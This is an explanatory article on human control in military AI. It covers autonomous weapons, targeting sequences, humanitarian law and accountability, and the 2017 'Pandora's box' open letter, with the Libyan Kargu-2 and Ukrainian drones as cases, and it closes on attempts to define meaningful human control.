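# Human control in military AI: human-machine teams, autonomous weapons and the "Pandora's box" warning

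## Autonomous weapons, targeting software and the law of attack

The debate over human control in military AI concerns how armed forces divide decisions between people and software when they find, choose and attack targets. Critics argue that each task handed to software reduces human responsibility and control, and that armed forces will find the change hard to undo. In 2017 an open letter to the United Nations compared this shift to opening Pandora's box. Defenders answer that well-designed systems can make attacks more accurate and still leave people accountable for them. The disputed equipment ranges from systems that only mark a suspicious vehicle on a screen to weapons that fire by themselves.

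An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. States still disagree over the wording, but this definition follows *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). Its sensors measure heat, shape, speed or radar signals, and the weapon strikes when the readings match a "target profile", a general description of the thing to hit, such as the radar signature of one type of military vehicle. The person who activated the weapon does not know which particular object will trigger it, or exactly when and where.

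None of this requires AI. A landmine works in the same way, and the ICRC counts mines as rudimentary autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* explains that the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty prohibits a Claymore mine that a victim sets off with a tripwire, but not one that a soldier fires by remote control. The explosive is identical, but the treaty distinguishes the two by whether a soldier chooses the victim and the moment. This is why selecting and attacking targets are the "critical functions" of a weapon. A missile that only steers itself, or locks on to a target that a person has already picked, is not autonomous in this sense.

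### One attack, step by step

The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* divides an attack on a target that turns up unexpectedly into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. If the target is a mobile rocket launcher, people or machines have to detect it, identify it, select it for attack, approve the attack, strike, and assess the result.

A sensor first detects an object on a road. Analysts turn more sensors on it and identify it as friend, enemy or neutral. They then work out what type of vehicle it is and, where they can, what its crew intends. They fix its position and keep it in view, because if they lose it they may have to identify it again. Selecting the target is often the slowest part. Staff check it against the no-strike list, the rules of engagement (a force's own orders on when it may shoot) and the law of war. They also estimate the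 damage to nearby people and buildings, and find a suitable weapon.

A person with the authority to engage then approves the attack. This may be an officer in the air operations centre or an aircrew to whom the centre has passed the authority. For certain sensitive targets, it is someone above the joint force commander. After a last confirmation that the target is hostile, the crew strikes, and analysts study the result. Planners usually start three or four days ahead for targets they know about. For a launcher that may drive off, the whole sequence may have to be completed within minutes, which is a large part of the appeal of software.

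Four kinds of system hand over different parts of this sequence:

| Step | Remotely piloted drone | Decision-support system | Supervised air defence, in automatic mode | Autonomous weapon without supervision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Crew, through the drone's sensors | Software | Software | Software |
| Identify | Crew and analysts | Software suggests, staff check | Software | Software, by target profile |
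| Select | Crew or commander | Software recommends, a person chooses | Software | Software |
| Approve | A person, for each attack | A person, for each attack | A person activates the system and can cancel | A person, once, at activation |
| Strike | Crew fires | Crew of a separate weapon | Software | Software |
| Assess | Crew and analysts | People, sometimes with software | Crew | People, afterwards, if they can observe the result |

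People still perform the critical functions of a basic drone, though remotely, so *Autonomous weapon systems, international law and meaningful human control*, an Australian Army article from the mid-2010s, does not define such drones as autonomous weapons. They do, however, shorten the sequence from finding a target to attacking it. According to the U.S. Air Force doctrine, when the aircraft that finds a target can also shoot it, its crew may be able to proceed without lengthy coordination and approval.

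A decision-support system is software that recommends targets or actions and leaves the formal decision to a person. According to the ICRC's *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence*, such tools combine satellite images, sensor data, social media posts and mobile phone signals into analyses, recommendations and predictions. They can help protect civilians, for instance by estimating likely casualties, helping staff choose a less destructive weapon or recognising the emblem on a hospital. However, the enemy deliberately changes its behaviour, so a system's training data can become outdated soon after the fighting starts. When several systems contribute to one decision, an error in one can also spread to the others.

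Supervised air defence is the oldest use of software to fire weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015) named the American Phalanx and C-RAM and Israel's Iron Dome as weapons that respond automatically to incoming munitions. It treated them as precursors to fully autonomous weapons, which it said did not yet exist. The ICRC now counts close-in defences of this kind as autonomous weapons that armed forces have used for years. The technology has advanced since 2015, but the disagreement is partly about definitions. Human Rights Watch kept the term for weapons without meaningful human control, while the ICRC applies it to any weapon that needs no human action between activation and strike.

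Most autonomous weapons today attack missiles, radars or warships in places where there are no civilians or where armed forces have kept civilians out. Many are fixed in place, and almost all have an operator who can intervene. The ICRC worries about the trend toward swarms, AI in targeting, wider sets of targets, and offensive weapons such as loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they find something to hit.

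### In the loop and on the loop

Official statements about these systems often describe a person who must approve each attack as "in the loop" and a person who supervises the system and can stop it as "on the loop". The drone crew and the officer with the decision-support system are in the loop, while the air-defence crew is on the loop.

Both labels describe where a person stands in the sequence, not what that person knows. One officer may study the imagery behind a recommendation for twenty minutes and reject it, while another accepts it at a glance because the last fifty looked fine, yet both are in the loop. The second officer shows what psychologists call automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should raise doubt. The ICRC notes that stress and pressure make this bias worse, and it calls an officer who attacks on the strength of the output alone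 a "human rubber stamp".

A person on the loop can cancel an attack, but that power is little use if the system fires before anyone can understand the screen. Yet such a person can also know more than the approving officer does. An air-defence commander who has studied the civilian flight routes, drawn a narrow engagement zone and set the system to fire only at fast, low objects has decided much of what it can attack before anything appears on the radar. The Asser Institute's *Legal Questions Related to the Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* finds it unclear whether a power to override, or even a duty to approve the target and fire, amounts to meaningful human control.

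### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

International humanitarian law, also called the law of armed conflict, applies to all these systems. Its duties fall on the people who plan, order and carry out attacks. Three of its rules matter most here.

- **Distinction** requires attackers to aim only at combatants and military objectives: a commander may attack a utility truck that enemy soldiers are using, but not the same model of truck when a family is fleeing in it.
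- **Proportionality** forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete military advantage: a commander may not destroy a single supply truck when the blast will probably bring down a crowded apartment block beside it.
- **Precautions** require everything feasible to spare civilians: if a crew could just as well use a weapon that lets it break off when a school bus comes into view, the rule may oblige it to choose that weapon.

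Each rule calls for a judgement about a particular place and moment. The user of an autonomous weapon must make that judgement at activation, for every strike the weapon might carry out over its whole area and running time. The ICRC concludes that this is workable only within tight limits. A warship or a radar is a military objective by its nature, so it will still be one an hour later. A civilian vehicle that an army has requisitioned to carry troops is a lawful target only while it does so. People are harder still to judge, because a soldier laying down a rifle to surrender and one about to raise it can be hard to tell apart from sensor data. The ICRC therefore wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects users cannot predict, and confines the rest to objects that are military by nature, away from civilians.

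The Australian Army article takes a more relaxed view, arguing that existing law is sufficient because a commander can always choose a setting that the machine can cope with. A weapon with a modest ability to tell targets apart might comply in open desert or in a hunt for submarines. The article also makes the fair point that people don't reliably judge proportionality well either.

The two positions are closer than they look, because the ICRC would also allow a weapon that hunts submarines. They disagree about whether commanders will use such weapons only in settings like that without a specific treaty. A precedent cited in Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* counts against the view that they will. Defenders of cluster munitions argued that forces could lawfully fire them at a lone military target in an empty desert, but even generally responsible armed forces went on to use them widely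 in populated areas.

### Who can answer for an unlawful attack

In 2019 the states in the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons agreed that accountability "cannot be transferred to machines". People and institutions therefore remain accountable, each through different legal mechanisms.

Bo, Bruun and Boulanin explain in *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022) that an operator can face trial for a war crime if they use such a weapon intending to attack protected people, or knowing that it will cause excessive civilian harm. Lawyers disagree about whether recklessness is enough, so an operator who takes an unjustified risk with an unpredictable weapon may not have committed an international crime.

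A commander is liable for ordering a crime and for failing to prevent or punish a subordinate's crime that the commander knew or should have known about. The second form of liability is hard to apply when software selected the target. Human Rights Watch argues that a machine has no criminal intent, so there is no subordinate's crime for the commander to prevent.

The state has the broadest responsibility, which covers any breach of humanitarian law by its agents, including breaches during a weapon's development. A court can hold the state responsible without first finding an individual guilty, but it cannot imprison anyone on that basis.

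In theory, the manufacturer may be liable in some legal systems under ordinary product liability law. In the United States, such claims are nearly impossible because contractors are immune if the government approved precise specifications, the weapon met them and the company hid no known danger. Contractors are also immune for harm in combat. After the warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a civilian airliner, in 1988, the victims' heirs could not sue the government or the maker of the air-defence weapon. *Are Programmers in or out of Control? (2024)* examines whether individual programmers could commit war crimes through their code, which is still an open question.

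Prosecutors may not be able to charge any of the four possible defendants. Bo and colleagues point out that many people set the parameters of an autonomous weapon, from its designers to the user who activates it, and that opaque software makes it harder to reconstruct what went wrong. These weapons can also keep digital logs, which might let investigators trace a decision better than after an ordinary firefight. Human Rights Watch expects that in most cases no individual could fairly be held responsible, an outcome known as a responsibility gap.

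### Two ways the line between human and machine blurs

Talk of a vanishing boundary between soldier and machine mixes two developments. One is that people and machines share decisions until nobody can say who made them. In *What, Why and When?*, Rickli, Mantellassi and Ladetto (2024) place military uses of AI on a scale that runs from tools, through collaboration, to human-machine teams. They use the word "team" only when the people and AI systems dividing a task adjust to each other, communicate both ways, swap tasks as the situation changes and share an understanding of it.

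By that standard, they found no true human-machine teams in 2024. Project Maven, a Pentagon programme whose software flags objects in surveillance footage, was more like a tool than a teammate. The "loyal wingman", an uncrewed aircraft that flies alongside a piloted one, came closer to being a teammate. But it can be unclear who made a decision well before software counts as a teammate. When image-recognition software marks a vehicle and a drone operator then destroys it, either the software or the operator could plausibly be said to have identified the target.

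The other development joins soldiers' bodies to devices through powered suits, implants or brain-computer links. Here it may be quite clear who decided to fire, but it is uncertain where the soldier ends and the equipment begins. That leaves unclear what an army may do to a soldier's body and whether the soldier can ever hand the equipment back.

Both developments raise the question of whether sharing decisions with machines weakens human control and responsibility or only moves them to an earlier stage, where designers and commanders set the limits. If it does weaken them, a second question is whether armed forces can reverse the change. The ICRC warns that present patterns of use "may become difficult to reverse", and the history of arms treaties partly supports this. States banned blinding laser weapons before anyone had fielded them, and the ban has held. Anti-personnel mines were in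 use for decades before states banned them, and although the number of victims has fallen enormously, some military powers still refuse to give up the mines before their rivals do. JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the heads of the United Nations and the ICRC again called for a binding agreement on weapons that are already in use.

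## The 2017 open letter and its warning that the step cannot be undone

The best-known warning that armed forces will struggle to reverse this change is an open letter of six short paragraphs. Toby Walsh, a professor of artificial intelligence at the University of New South Wales (UNSW) in Sydney, released it on 21 August 2017 at an AI conference in Melbourne. UNSW's press release, *World's tech leaders urge UN to ban killer robots*, lists 116 signatories, all leaders of robotics and AI companies, from 26 countries. Four days later there were 126 founders and directors from 28 countries, according to *Company founders demand UN action on killer robots* by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of groups that wants a treaty against autonomous weapons.

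The signatories included Elon Musk, DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. A later copy, the Future of Life Institute's *An Open Letter to the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2017), also lists Geoffrey Hinton. Most of the other signatories ran small civilian firms, including one that sold coffee made by robot arms and another that built bionic hands.

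The signatories addressed the states that belong to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular weapons such as mines. They welcomed the group of experts on autonomous weapons that those states had just set up, and offered it technical advice. They regretted that the group's first meeting, due to open the day the letter was released, had been cancelled because a few states had not paid their contributions. They asked governments to "double their efforts" at the next meeting and to find ways to prevent an arms race, protect civilians from misuse of the weapons and avoid destabilising effects.

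The warning takes up one paragraph of *An Open Letter to the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*, in the version filed under the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. The signatories predicted wars on a larger scale than ever, "at timescales faster than humans can comprehend". They feared that despots and terrorists would use autonomous weapons against innocent people and that hackers would make the weapons misbehave. "Once this Pandora's box is opened, it will be hard to close," they wrote. They did not say it would be impossible to close, and they did not explain why it would be hard.

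The letter does not contain the word "ban" or define an autonomous weapon. It also does not mention human control or who would be held responsible for an unlawful attack.

### Did the signatories demand a ban?

News outlets reported that the letter's signatories had called for a ban. James Madison University's *Elon Musk leads 116 experts calling for outright ban of killer robots* (2017) preserves the Guardian's headline. Fortune's *Elon Musk and AI Experts Call for Total Ban on Robotic Weapons* (Morris, 2017) has a similar headline, but describes the letter itself as "more circumspect" and traces the demand for a ban to the accompanying press release. IEEE Spectrum's *Industry Urges United Nations to Ban Lethal Autonomous Weapons* printed the letter's full text, which does not call for a ban.

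The call for a ban in the headlines also appeared in statements by the letter's supporters. Walsh told IEEE Spectrum that an international ban, like those on chemical weapons and blinding lasers, was probably the best approach. In the UNSW release, Ryan Gariepy of Clearpath Robotics, the first person to sign, called for a ban "on an international scale", and Russell backed a treaty. A week later, in a statement published by Human Rights Watch (2017), the campaign's coordinator told diplomats that the letter "should be viewed as supporting" an earlier call for a ban. Article 36 belongs to the same campaign, but its *We do not have long to act* distinguished the letter from that earlier call.

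The press was wrong that the letter called for a ban, although the man who organised it did want one. The letter therefore doesn't prove that its signatories supported a ban, because a founder who preferred regulation could also have signed it.

The call for a ban is in the Future of Life Institute's earlier *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015), which Walsh also helped to organise and which now has more than 34,000 signatures. Its signatories asked for "a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". They exempted cruise missiles and remotely piloted drones because people make the targeting decisions for those. They also gave some of the reasoning missing from the 2017 letter.

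### Extending the warning to human-machine teams

Both letters are about weapons that pick and attack targets by themselves, and neither discusses human-machine teams. Their description does not cover a staff in which software recommends targets and an officer approves each strike, so anyone who applies the Pandora's box warning to such a staff needs a further argument.

One possible argument is that human control can become hard to restore even while a person is still in the loop. Once a staff works with targeting software, it handles more targets than its people could examine unaided. The officer still makes the formal decision but knows less and less about the basis for it. Removing the approval step would then save time and change little else, and a commander facing heavy jamming or a rush of targets might well remove it. Restoring real human checks would mean finding more analysts and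 accepting fewer strikes, which few commanders would choose to do in wartime.

The technical part of this looks sound. Gariepy told IEEE Spectrum that he knew of no feature that both makes a semi-autonomous weapon fully autonomous and lets an outsider easily audit the change. The rest is a prediction about how military organisations behave, but an army might well keep a slow approval stage for decades because its lawyers, allies or officers insist on it.

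### Five reasons why going back might be hard

The claim that the step is hard to reverse rests on at least five premises:

1. The components are cheap and widely available.
2. Others can copy the software once somebody has written it.
3. No state will give up the weapons while its rivals keep them.
4. Attacks become too fast for people to handle without automatic responses.
5. Forces that depend on the software lose the skills and staff they would need to do without it.

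The 2017 signatories mentioned only speed and the arms race. The point about cheap components comes from the 2015 letter, whose prediction of a black market also implies that the technology will spread by copying or theft. The loss of skills appears in neither letter.

The 2015 signatories argued that autonomous weapons, unlike nuclear ones, need no costly or scarce raw materials and would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". On small drones they have been largely right. The Kargu-2, a Turkish attack drone that can steer itself, is a quadcopter similar to a consumer model. Yeni Şafak's *Turkish defense firm STM's drone sold to over 10 countries in 2024* (2025) indicates how quickly the Kargu family has spread. A low price helps a weapon spread, but it does not by itself prevent governments from withdrawing the weapon. Most states have renounced anti-personnel mines, which cost very little.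 Low prices are more worrying in the case of militias and terrorist groups, because they sign no treaties.

Unlike mines, software can be copied. A state that scraps its drones can keep the targeting program, and a thief can copy it without depriving the owner of it. But a copied program becomes less effective as its training data goes out of date. The ICRC's warning about outdated training data applies equally to a drone that recognises vehicles. To keep such a weapon effective, people must gather new images, label them and test the result. A government can disband the organisation that does this work, and a militia may never manage to build one. A militia may also not care much if its program is out of date. *Libya’s UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*, from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, argues that the earliest users will be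 those willing to try highly imperfect weapons with little concern for the harm they cause. Copying therefore makes unreliable autonomous weapons harder to get rid of than reliable ones.

In 2015 the signatories called a global arms race "virtually inevitable" if any major power pushed ahead. Two years later Morris thought one was arguably under way, and named Raytheon, Dassault, MiG and BAE Systems among the firms with autonomous weapons or their precursors available or in development. None of these firms is on the list of signatories. In the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021), the law professor Hitoshi Nasu concluded that a weapons treaty works only where states share a political interest in it and the weapon's drawbacks outweigh its expected benefits. Nasu doubted that autonomous weapons meet that test. But the result depends on the weapon, since a navy would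 give up much more by switching off its automatic missile defences than by renouncing a drone that hunts individual people in a city.

The premise that combat moves too fast for human decisions is plainly true for incoming missiles, and warships had automatic guns for this reason long before 2017. It is much weaker for attacks on a parked truck or a trench, where, if the radio works, a person usually has time to decide. Speed could become a general problem if both sides attack with large swarms, because a crew cannot approve hundreds of shots one at a time. Even then, people would need a fast defence against machines, which does not require them to hand over the choice of human targets.

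A force that automates targeting could lose the skills and staff to do it by hand. Analysts who no longer compare images by hand get worse at it, their posts disappear from the budget, and the officers who learned the older method retire. The force could rebuild those skills in peacetime, but would find it much harder during a war. The argument is plausible, but neither letter offers any evidence for it, and researchers would have to measure how quickly a targeting staff loses such skills.

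The argument about autonomous weapons depends mostly on the premise of competition, while the argument about human-machine teams depends mostly on the loss of staff, the least tested of the five premises.

### What the ban on blinding lasers can teach

The CCW itself contains a counterexample, a protocol that prohibits laser weapons specifically designed to blind people permanently. States adopted it in October 1995, before anyone had fielded such weapons. The 2015 signatories cited it as a treaty that most physicists supported.

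The case disproves the broadest version of the Pandora argument, that no state will forgo a weapon it could build. It also shows that states can ban a weapon without giving up the technology's other uses. The protocol forbids only a type of weapon, so armies kept the lasers that measure distances and guide bombs.

Whether the lesson applies to software depends first on detection. An inspector can examine a laser built to blind, and its victims have characteristic eye injuries, but autonomy may be only a setting. Zak Kallenborn, a drone specialist at George Mason University, pointed out that a Kargu-2 attacking by itself looks exactly like one under manual control. Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* reprints his article as teaching material.

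Blinding lasers and autonomous weapons also differ in military value. An army gains little from blinding a soldier it can already shoot, so states gave up little by banning the lasers in 1995. But an autonomous drone can complete its attack when the enemy jams its radio, which an ordinary drone cannot do. By Nasu's test, a general ban on autonomous weapons would be a hard case, unlike the laser ban.

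A narrower ban might have better prospects. The laser protocol defines the weapons it bans by what their designers meant them to do to people, and the ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people has a similar structure. Designers leave evidence of their intent even when the weapon's casing shows none. STM, the maker of the Kargu-2, has advertised algorithms that work against targets such as a "vehicle, person etc.", and a company that trains software to recognise people needs pictures of people and records of its tests. Inspectors could look for those if governments let them in, which the laser protocol never had to require.

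### Objections from 2015 and 2017

One of the three main objections critics raised at the time concerned enforcement. Turner argued in *We should regulate, not ban killer robots* that AI increasingly serves many purposes, so banning a single application would become ever more difficult. A ban on one use can still be coherent. The laser protocol is such a ban, and the chemical industry has carried on under bans on chemical weapons. Enforcement remains a problem, however, and Gariepy suggested enforcing something different, namely fail-safes that outsiders could audit, designed to trace an attack to the person who authorised it. These would suit both human-machine teams and autonomous weapons, without requiring agreement on where one ends and the other begins.

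Others replied that the box was already open. In The Irish Times' *We can't terminate killer robots*, the writer Philip Ball suggested asking the signatories why they had not thought of this sooner. The philosopher Jai Galliott had made a related point about the 2015 letter, as Walsh acknowledged when answering him in The Conversation's *We should not dismiss the dangers of killer robots so quickly*. History supports them, since automatic air defences and Israel's Harpy, which dates from the 1980s, are older than either letter. The Harpy is not purely defensive, as it can circle for up to nine hours searching for the radar of an air-defence battery, and dives on any that it finds.

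These older weapons all have targets that are easy to recognise. As Kallenborn put it, a child walking down the street does not carry a high-powered radar in a backpack, whereas image-recognition software might mistake the child for a soldier. Decades of using radar-hunting drones therefore don't show that software can safely pick out people. But that history does undermine the image of a box that opens once, because there seem to be several steps, and states can stop between them. Armed forces used the Harpy and the Phalanx for many years without moving on to machines that hunt people, and in 2021 the ICRC still described the use of autonomous weapons as highly constrained.

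The third objection is that if one side holds back, the other gains an advantage. Tom Simpson, an Oxford philosopher, replied to the 2015 letter in the University of Oxford's *Will killer robots be the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow?* by building on its comparison of autonomous weapons to Kalashnikovs. He argued that if someone is about to produce an excellent cheap rifle, a responsible government prepares for it, and that until a universal ban has taken hold, "readiness for war cannot be wrong". Mary-Anne Williams, a roboticist who had signed the 2015 letter, shared some of this worry. She told IEEE Spectrum that a ban might stop countries such as Australia from building defensive robots and leave them exposed to anyone who ignored it.

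Part of the answer is that both groups of signatories wanted an agreement among states, not for one side to disarm alone. They could also argue from the Kalashnikov comparison that if the weapons are cheap and easy to copy, the country that develops them first will soon face opponents that have them too, and will lose its advantage. This gives a leading power a selfish reason to want limits, but only if it expects its rivals to keep them.

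Simpson also made an argument that is harder to answer: defending against a swarm takes a swarm of one's own, and whether the algorithm identifies machines or people is "a matter of detail", so there is no clear line between offensive and defensive weapons. This is close to right as engineering, but the detail is decisive under the law of armed conflict, because a swarm that shoots only at drones does not have to judge whether a person is a civilian or is trying to surrender. "Offensive" was probably the wrong word for the 2015 signatories to choose, and a limit on the kind of target would have been easier to justify.

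### What happened in Libya

The first widely reported test of the prediction came in March 2021. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), which monitored the country's arms embargo, described a 2020 offensive by Tripoli government forces against those of Khalifa Haftar. One paragraph of its 548-page report drew worldwide attention. The panel wrote that combat drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2", along with other loitering munitions, had hunted down supply convoys and retreating troops. It added that operators had programmed the autonomous systems to attack "without requiring data connectivity", a capability it called "fire, forget and find".

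The panel attributed no death to a Kargu-2 and gave no place or date for any attack by one, though several publications concluded that a robot had killed people on its own. Because the panel used the word "or", it is unclear which weapon attacked which convoy. A separate table dates the panel's identification of the Kargu-2 to 27 May 2020 and names Turkey as the supplier, but that entry concerns a breach of the embargo, not how the drone was used.

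Some of the confusion came from one sentence in the panel's text about "significant casualties". An article in The Verge, which Rešlová's case study reproduces, applied it to Haftar's forces. But "these suffered significant casualties" refers to the Pantsir S-1, a Russian-made air-defence system named at the end of the preceding sentence. George Mason University's *Autonomous weapons aren’t science fiction* (2021) also said that the Kargu-2 had contributed to casualties, which the panel had not established. Kallenborn was more careful on the same page, saying that the drone can attack people autonomously but that nobody knows whether it did.

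On the evidence, the Kargu-2s may have flown to an area and searched for targets by themselves, which would make them autonomous weapons by any common definition. Or the software may only have locked on to a target and followed it, as older guided missiles do. UNIDIR considered it impossible to tell, and expected the truth to lie somewhere between the two. Jack McDonald, a war studies lecturer interviewed by The Verge, noted that the fighting also involved long-range missiles and howitzers, so investigators could hardly attribute any particular casualty to one weapon.

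Turkey denied the account. STM's chief executive, Ozgur Guleryuz, insisted on "a manual operator pressing a button", the EurAsian Times reported. The defence official Ismail Demir ruled out an attack without a final human order, according to TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report*. Both had obvious reasons to say so, but the main public evidence for the drone's abilities is STM's own advertising, which was meant to sell it. UNIDIR remarked that marketing claims about AI are often about as credible as a malign actor's assurance that a human stays in the loop.

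Nasu thought the argument over the first killing by a robot was misguided. The important question, in his view, is whether the weapon could tell fighters from civilians and recognise someone who was wounded or trying to surrender. The second ability mattered in Libya because the people under attack were retreating. A drone that detects weapons might treat a dropped rifle as a sign of surrender, but it would misjudge someone too badly hurt to let go of one.

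Libya gives the Pandora argument limited support. By 2020, despite an arms embargo, a party to the civil war there had obtained a cheap drone whose maker advertised autonomous attack. That bears out the signatories' fear that such weapons would spread quickly. It is still unknown whether anyone used the autonomous mode on people, and the difficulty of finding out is evidence of the verification problem.

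### Drones in Ukraine that finish an attack without a radio link

The pressures are easier to see in Ukraine, because both sides there jam each other's drones every day. The pilot of a small attack drone watches its video and steers by radio. Close to the target the signal often fails, because of jamming or because the drone has dropped behind a building or a hill. With terminal guidance, the pilot marks the target on the screen while the video still works, the software tracks it from frame to frame, and the drone steers itself to the target after the link is lost.

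In this form, a person has found, identified and selected the target and approved the attack, and the software only carries out the strike. The drone is not an autonomous weapon as long as it stays with the object the pilot marked. It becomes one if it can lose that object and choose another, or if the pilot only sends it to an area to look for vehicles. The same airframe, camera and processor could do all of this. Even when the drone stays with the marked object, nobody can call off the attack if a civilian comes into view after the link is lost.

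Evidence from the autumn of 2026 suggests that people still make most of the decisions. UNN's *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* ("Without GPS and a constant link", 2026), a Ukrainian news agency report, found that AI helps drones and missiles navigate, recognise targets and correct their course under jamming, but cannot yet fully replace the operator. Both sides continue to develop the technology. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, relayed a Ukrainian statement that Russia had begun using the Koshchei, a new reconnaissance drone with AI capabilities and obstacle avoidance, and also described ground robots becoming more autonomous. Neither development shows that a machine now selects targets. There are few independent figures on how often drones hit or how many have terminal guidance, so its share in the fighting remains uncertain.

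A rival solution to jamming is to control the drone through a fibre-optic cable. Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%*, reported that drones trailing such a cable make up 70% of the drones Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. The cable carries the pilot's commands and the video without emitting a radio signal that could be jammed. The pilot can keep control until impact and can still turn the drone away.

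This counts against the premise that competition drives armed forces toward autonomy. Jamming is the strongest military reason to let a small drone finish its attack alone, yet one large force has mostly responded with cable-controlled drones, which leave the pilot in charge. But the figure covers only the National Guard, and a cable limits a drone's range and can snag or break. The case for autonomous software is as strong as before for longer flights and for units without cable.

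## Meaningful human control: the phrase and the attempts to define it

A pilot who can still turn a drone away just before impact plainly controls the attack. It is harder to say that of someone who presses a "fire button" every time a light comes on and knows nothing else about the target. Article 36, a British group that works on weapons law, put this example to diplomats in Geneva in November 2013 in its paper *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems*. The person is in the loop and no attack happens without them, but an electrical relay could do the same job. Article 36 called what this person lacks "meaningful human control".

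The group had coined the phrase that April in an argument with its own government. A minister, Lord Astor, had just promised the House of Lords that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) compared this promise with a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note. In the note, the ministry imagined an unmanned aircraft that searches an area for one type of target and reports to a supervisor, who decides whether to attack. The ministry wrote that it would then be "only a small technical step" to let the aircraft fire based on its own sensors. It said this would be "entirely legal" as long as the system properly assessed the principles of humanitarian law, but expected that to be very difficult for a machine.

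The minister and the ministry did not strictly contradict each other, because somebody always sets some parameters of an autonomous weapon's mission, and on a loose reading that is human control. Article 36 added the word "meaningful" to exclude this reading. It asked that operators and planners have adequate information about the target area, why the system suggests a particular object as a target, and the effects of the weapon. It also wanted an operator to have to take a positive action to start the attack, and the people who assess the information and carry out the attack to be accountable for the result.

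Article 36 also specified that people must control "individual attacks". Many later users dropped those words. The 2015 open letter, for example, referred to weapons "beyond meaningful human control". UNIDIR's *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014) warned that the shortened phrase could refer to control of the weapon system, its critical functions or each attack. A navy that can switch off a missile battery controls the system, but it controls the individual attacks only if somebody has judged each of them.

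### The four elements of 2016

Article 36 expanded its list into four elements for a meeting in Geneva in April 2016. Richard Moyes, the group's managing partner, had developed them with the political scientist Heather Roff. Their paper *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* explains the four elements more fully.

The technology has to be predictable, reliable and transparent. A predictable weapon responds to a given situation in the expected way. A reliable one seldom fails and causes little harm when it fails, for instance by disarming itself when a sensor breaks. Transparency means that ordinary users can understand how the weapon works. Roff and Moyes want operators to be able to question a system about the goals and reasoning behind its actions, through an interface that suits a practical user and not "an ideal user in a lab". Predictability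 alone guarantees little. UNIDIR asked whether anyone would accept a targeting program that classed all males between 15 and 45 as combatants. The program would be perfectly predictable but would mark civilians, such as farmers and schoolboys, for attack.

The user also needs accurate information about the outcome sought, the weapon and the place. A commander has to know which objects match the target profile, including unintended ones, and whether the warhead scatters fragments over a wide area or fires a single projectile at the target. Article 36 had illustrated the difficulty in 2013 with sensor-fused artillery shells such as the German SMArt 155. A crew fires the shell over a chosen area, where its sensors search for a sign such as the heat of a combat vehicle's engine, and it strikes the first object that matches. Tractors, lorries and school buses also have warm engines, so heat is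 only a "proxy indicator" of an enemy vehicle, and the commander needs to know what else is in the area as much as how the shell works.

The third element is timely human judgement and action, with the potential for timely intervention. Somebody must decide to activate the weapon while the information is still current, because a road that was empty at noon may not be empty at four. If the weapon runs for a long time, its users may also need a way to stop it. Roff and Moyes interpret this element very broadly, allowing "timely" to mean anything from picoseconds to days and another system to do the intervening. An automatic cut-off that trips in a microsecond is a sensible safety device, but it carries out a judgement that somebody made earlier, and it is doubtful whether that should count as human intervention.

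The last element, accountability, covers the commander who orders an attack as well as the organisations that build and maintain the weapon and supply the information. Roff and Moyes value it partly because people who expect to face consequences take more care. The law cannot always provide this accountability, because many of the people involved in an attack may escape liability.

None of the four elements comes with a threshold. Article 36 admitted that each needs a test of "sufficiency" and that it was unclear, for example, how much information about the surroundings is enough. It was firmer about the word "attack". Humanitarian law requires people to judge each attack but does not specify how large one attack may be. A commander might reasonably treat a group of armoured vehicles in a valley as the object of one attack. If those vehicles are scattered across a province and a weapon strikes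 them one after another, a single decision covers what used to take many, and the commander knows much less about each strike. Armies could stretch the term a little with every new weapon and still claim to obey the law. This is probably Article 36's strongest argument, because it holds however good the software becomes. It also counters the claim that existing law is sufficient, since a duty to judge every attack protects few people if an attack can be as large as a campaign.

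### What area and duration do to control

Article 36 argued that a larger search area and a longer running time always reduce control when the surroundings are equally complex. A calculation with invented figures shows how quickly control declines.

Suppose a weapon searches for one type of military vehicle. In each square kilometre, an average of 0.5 civilian vehicles resembling the target come into view every hour, and the software wrongly matches 1% of these lookalikes to its target profile. The expected number of false matches is the number of lookalikes per square kilometre per hour, multiplied by the area searched, the duration of the search and the false-match rate.

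| Invented example | Small search | Large search |
|---|---|---|
| Area | 4 square kilometres | 400 square kilometres |
| Duration | Half an hour | 10 hours |
| Lookalikes expected | 1 | 2,000 |
| False matches expected | 0.01 | 20 |

With the same software, about one small search in a hundred would produce a false match, while the large search would produce 20 on average. To make the large search as safe as the small one, engineers would have to reduce the false-match rate from 1 in 100 to 1 in 200,000. The commander can achieve the same improvement by drawing a smaller box and setting a shorter timer.

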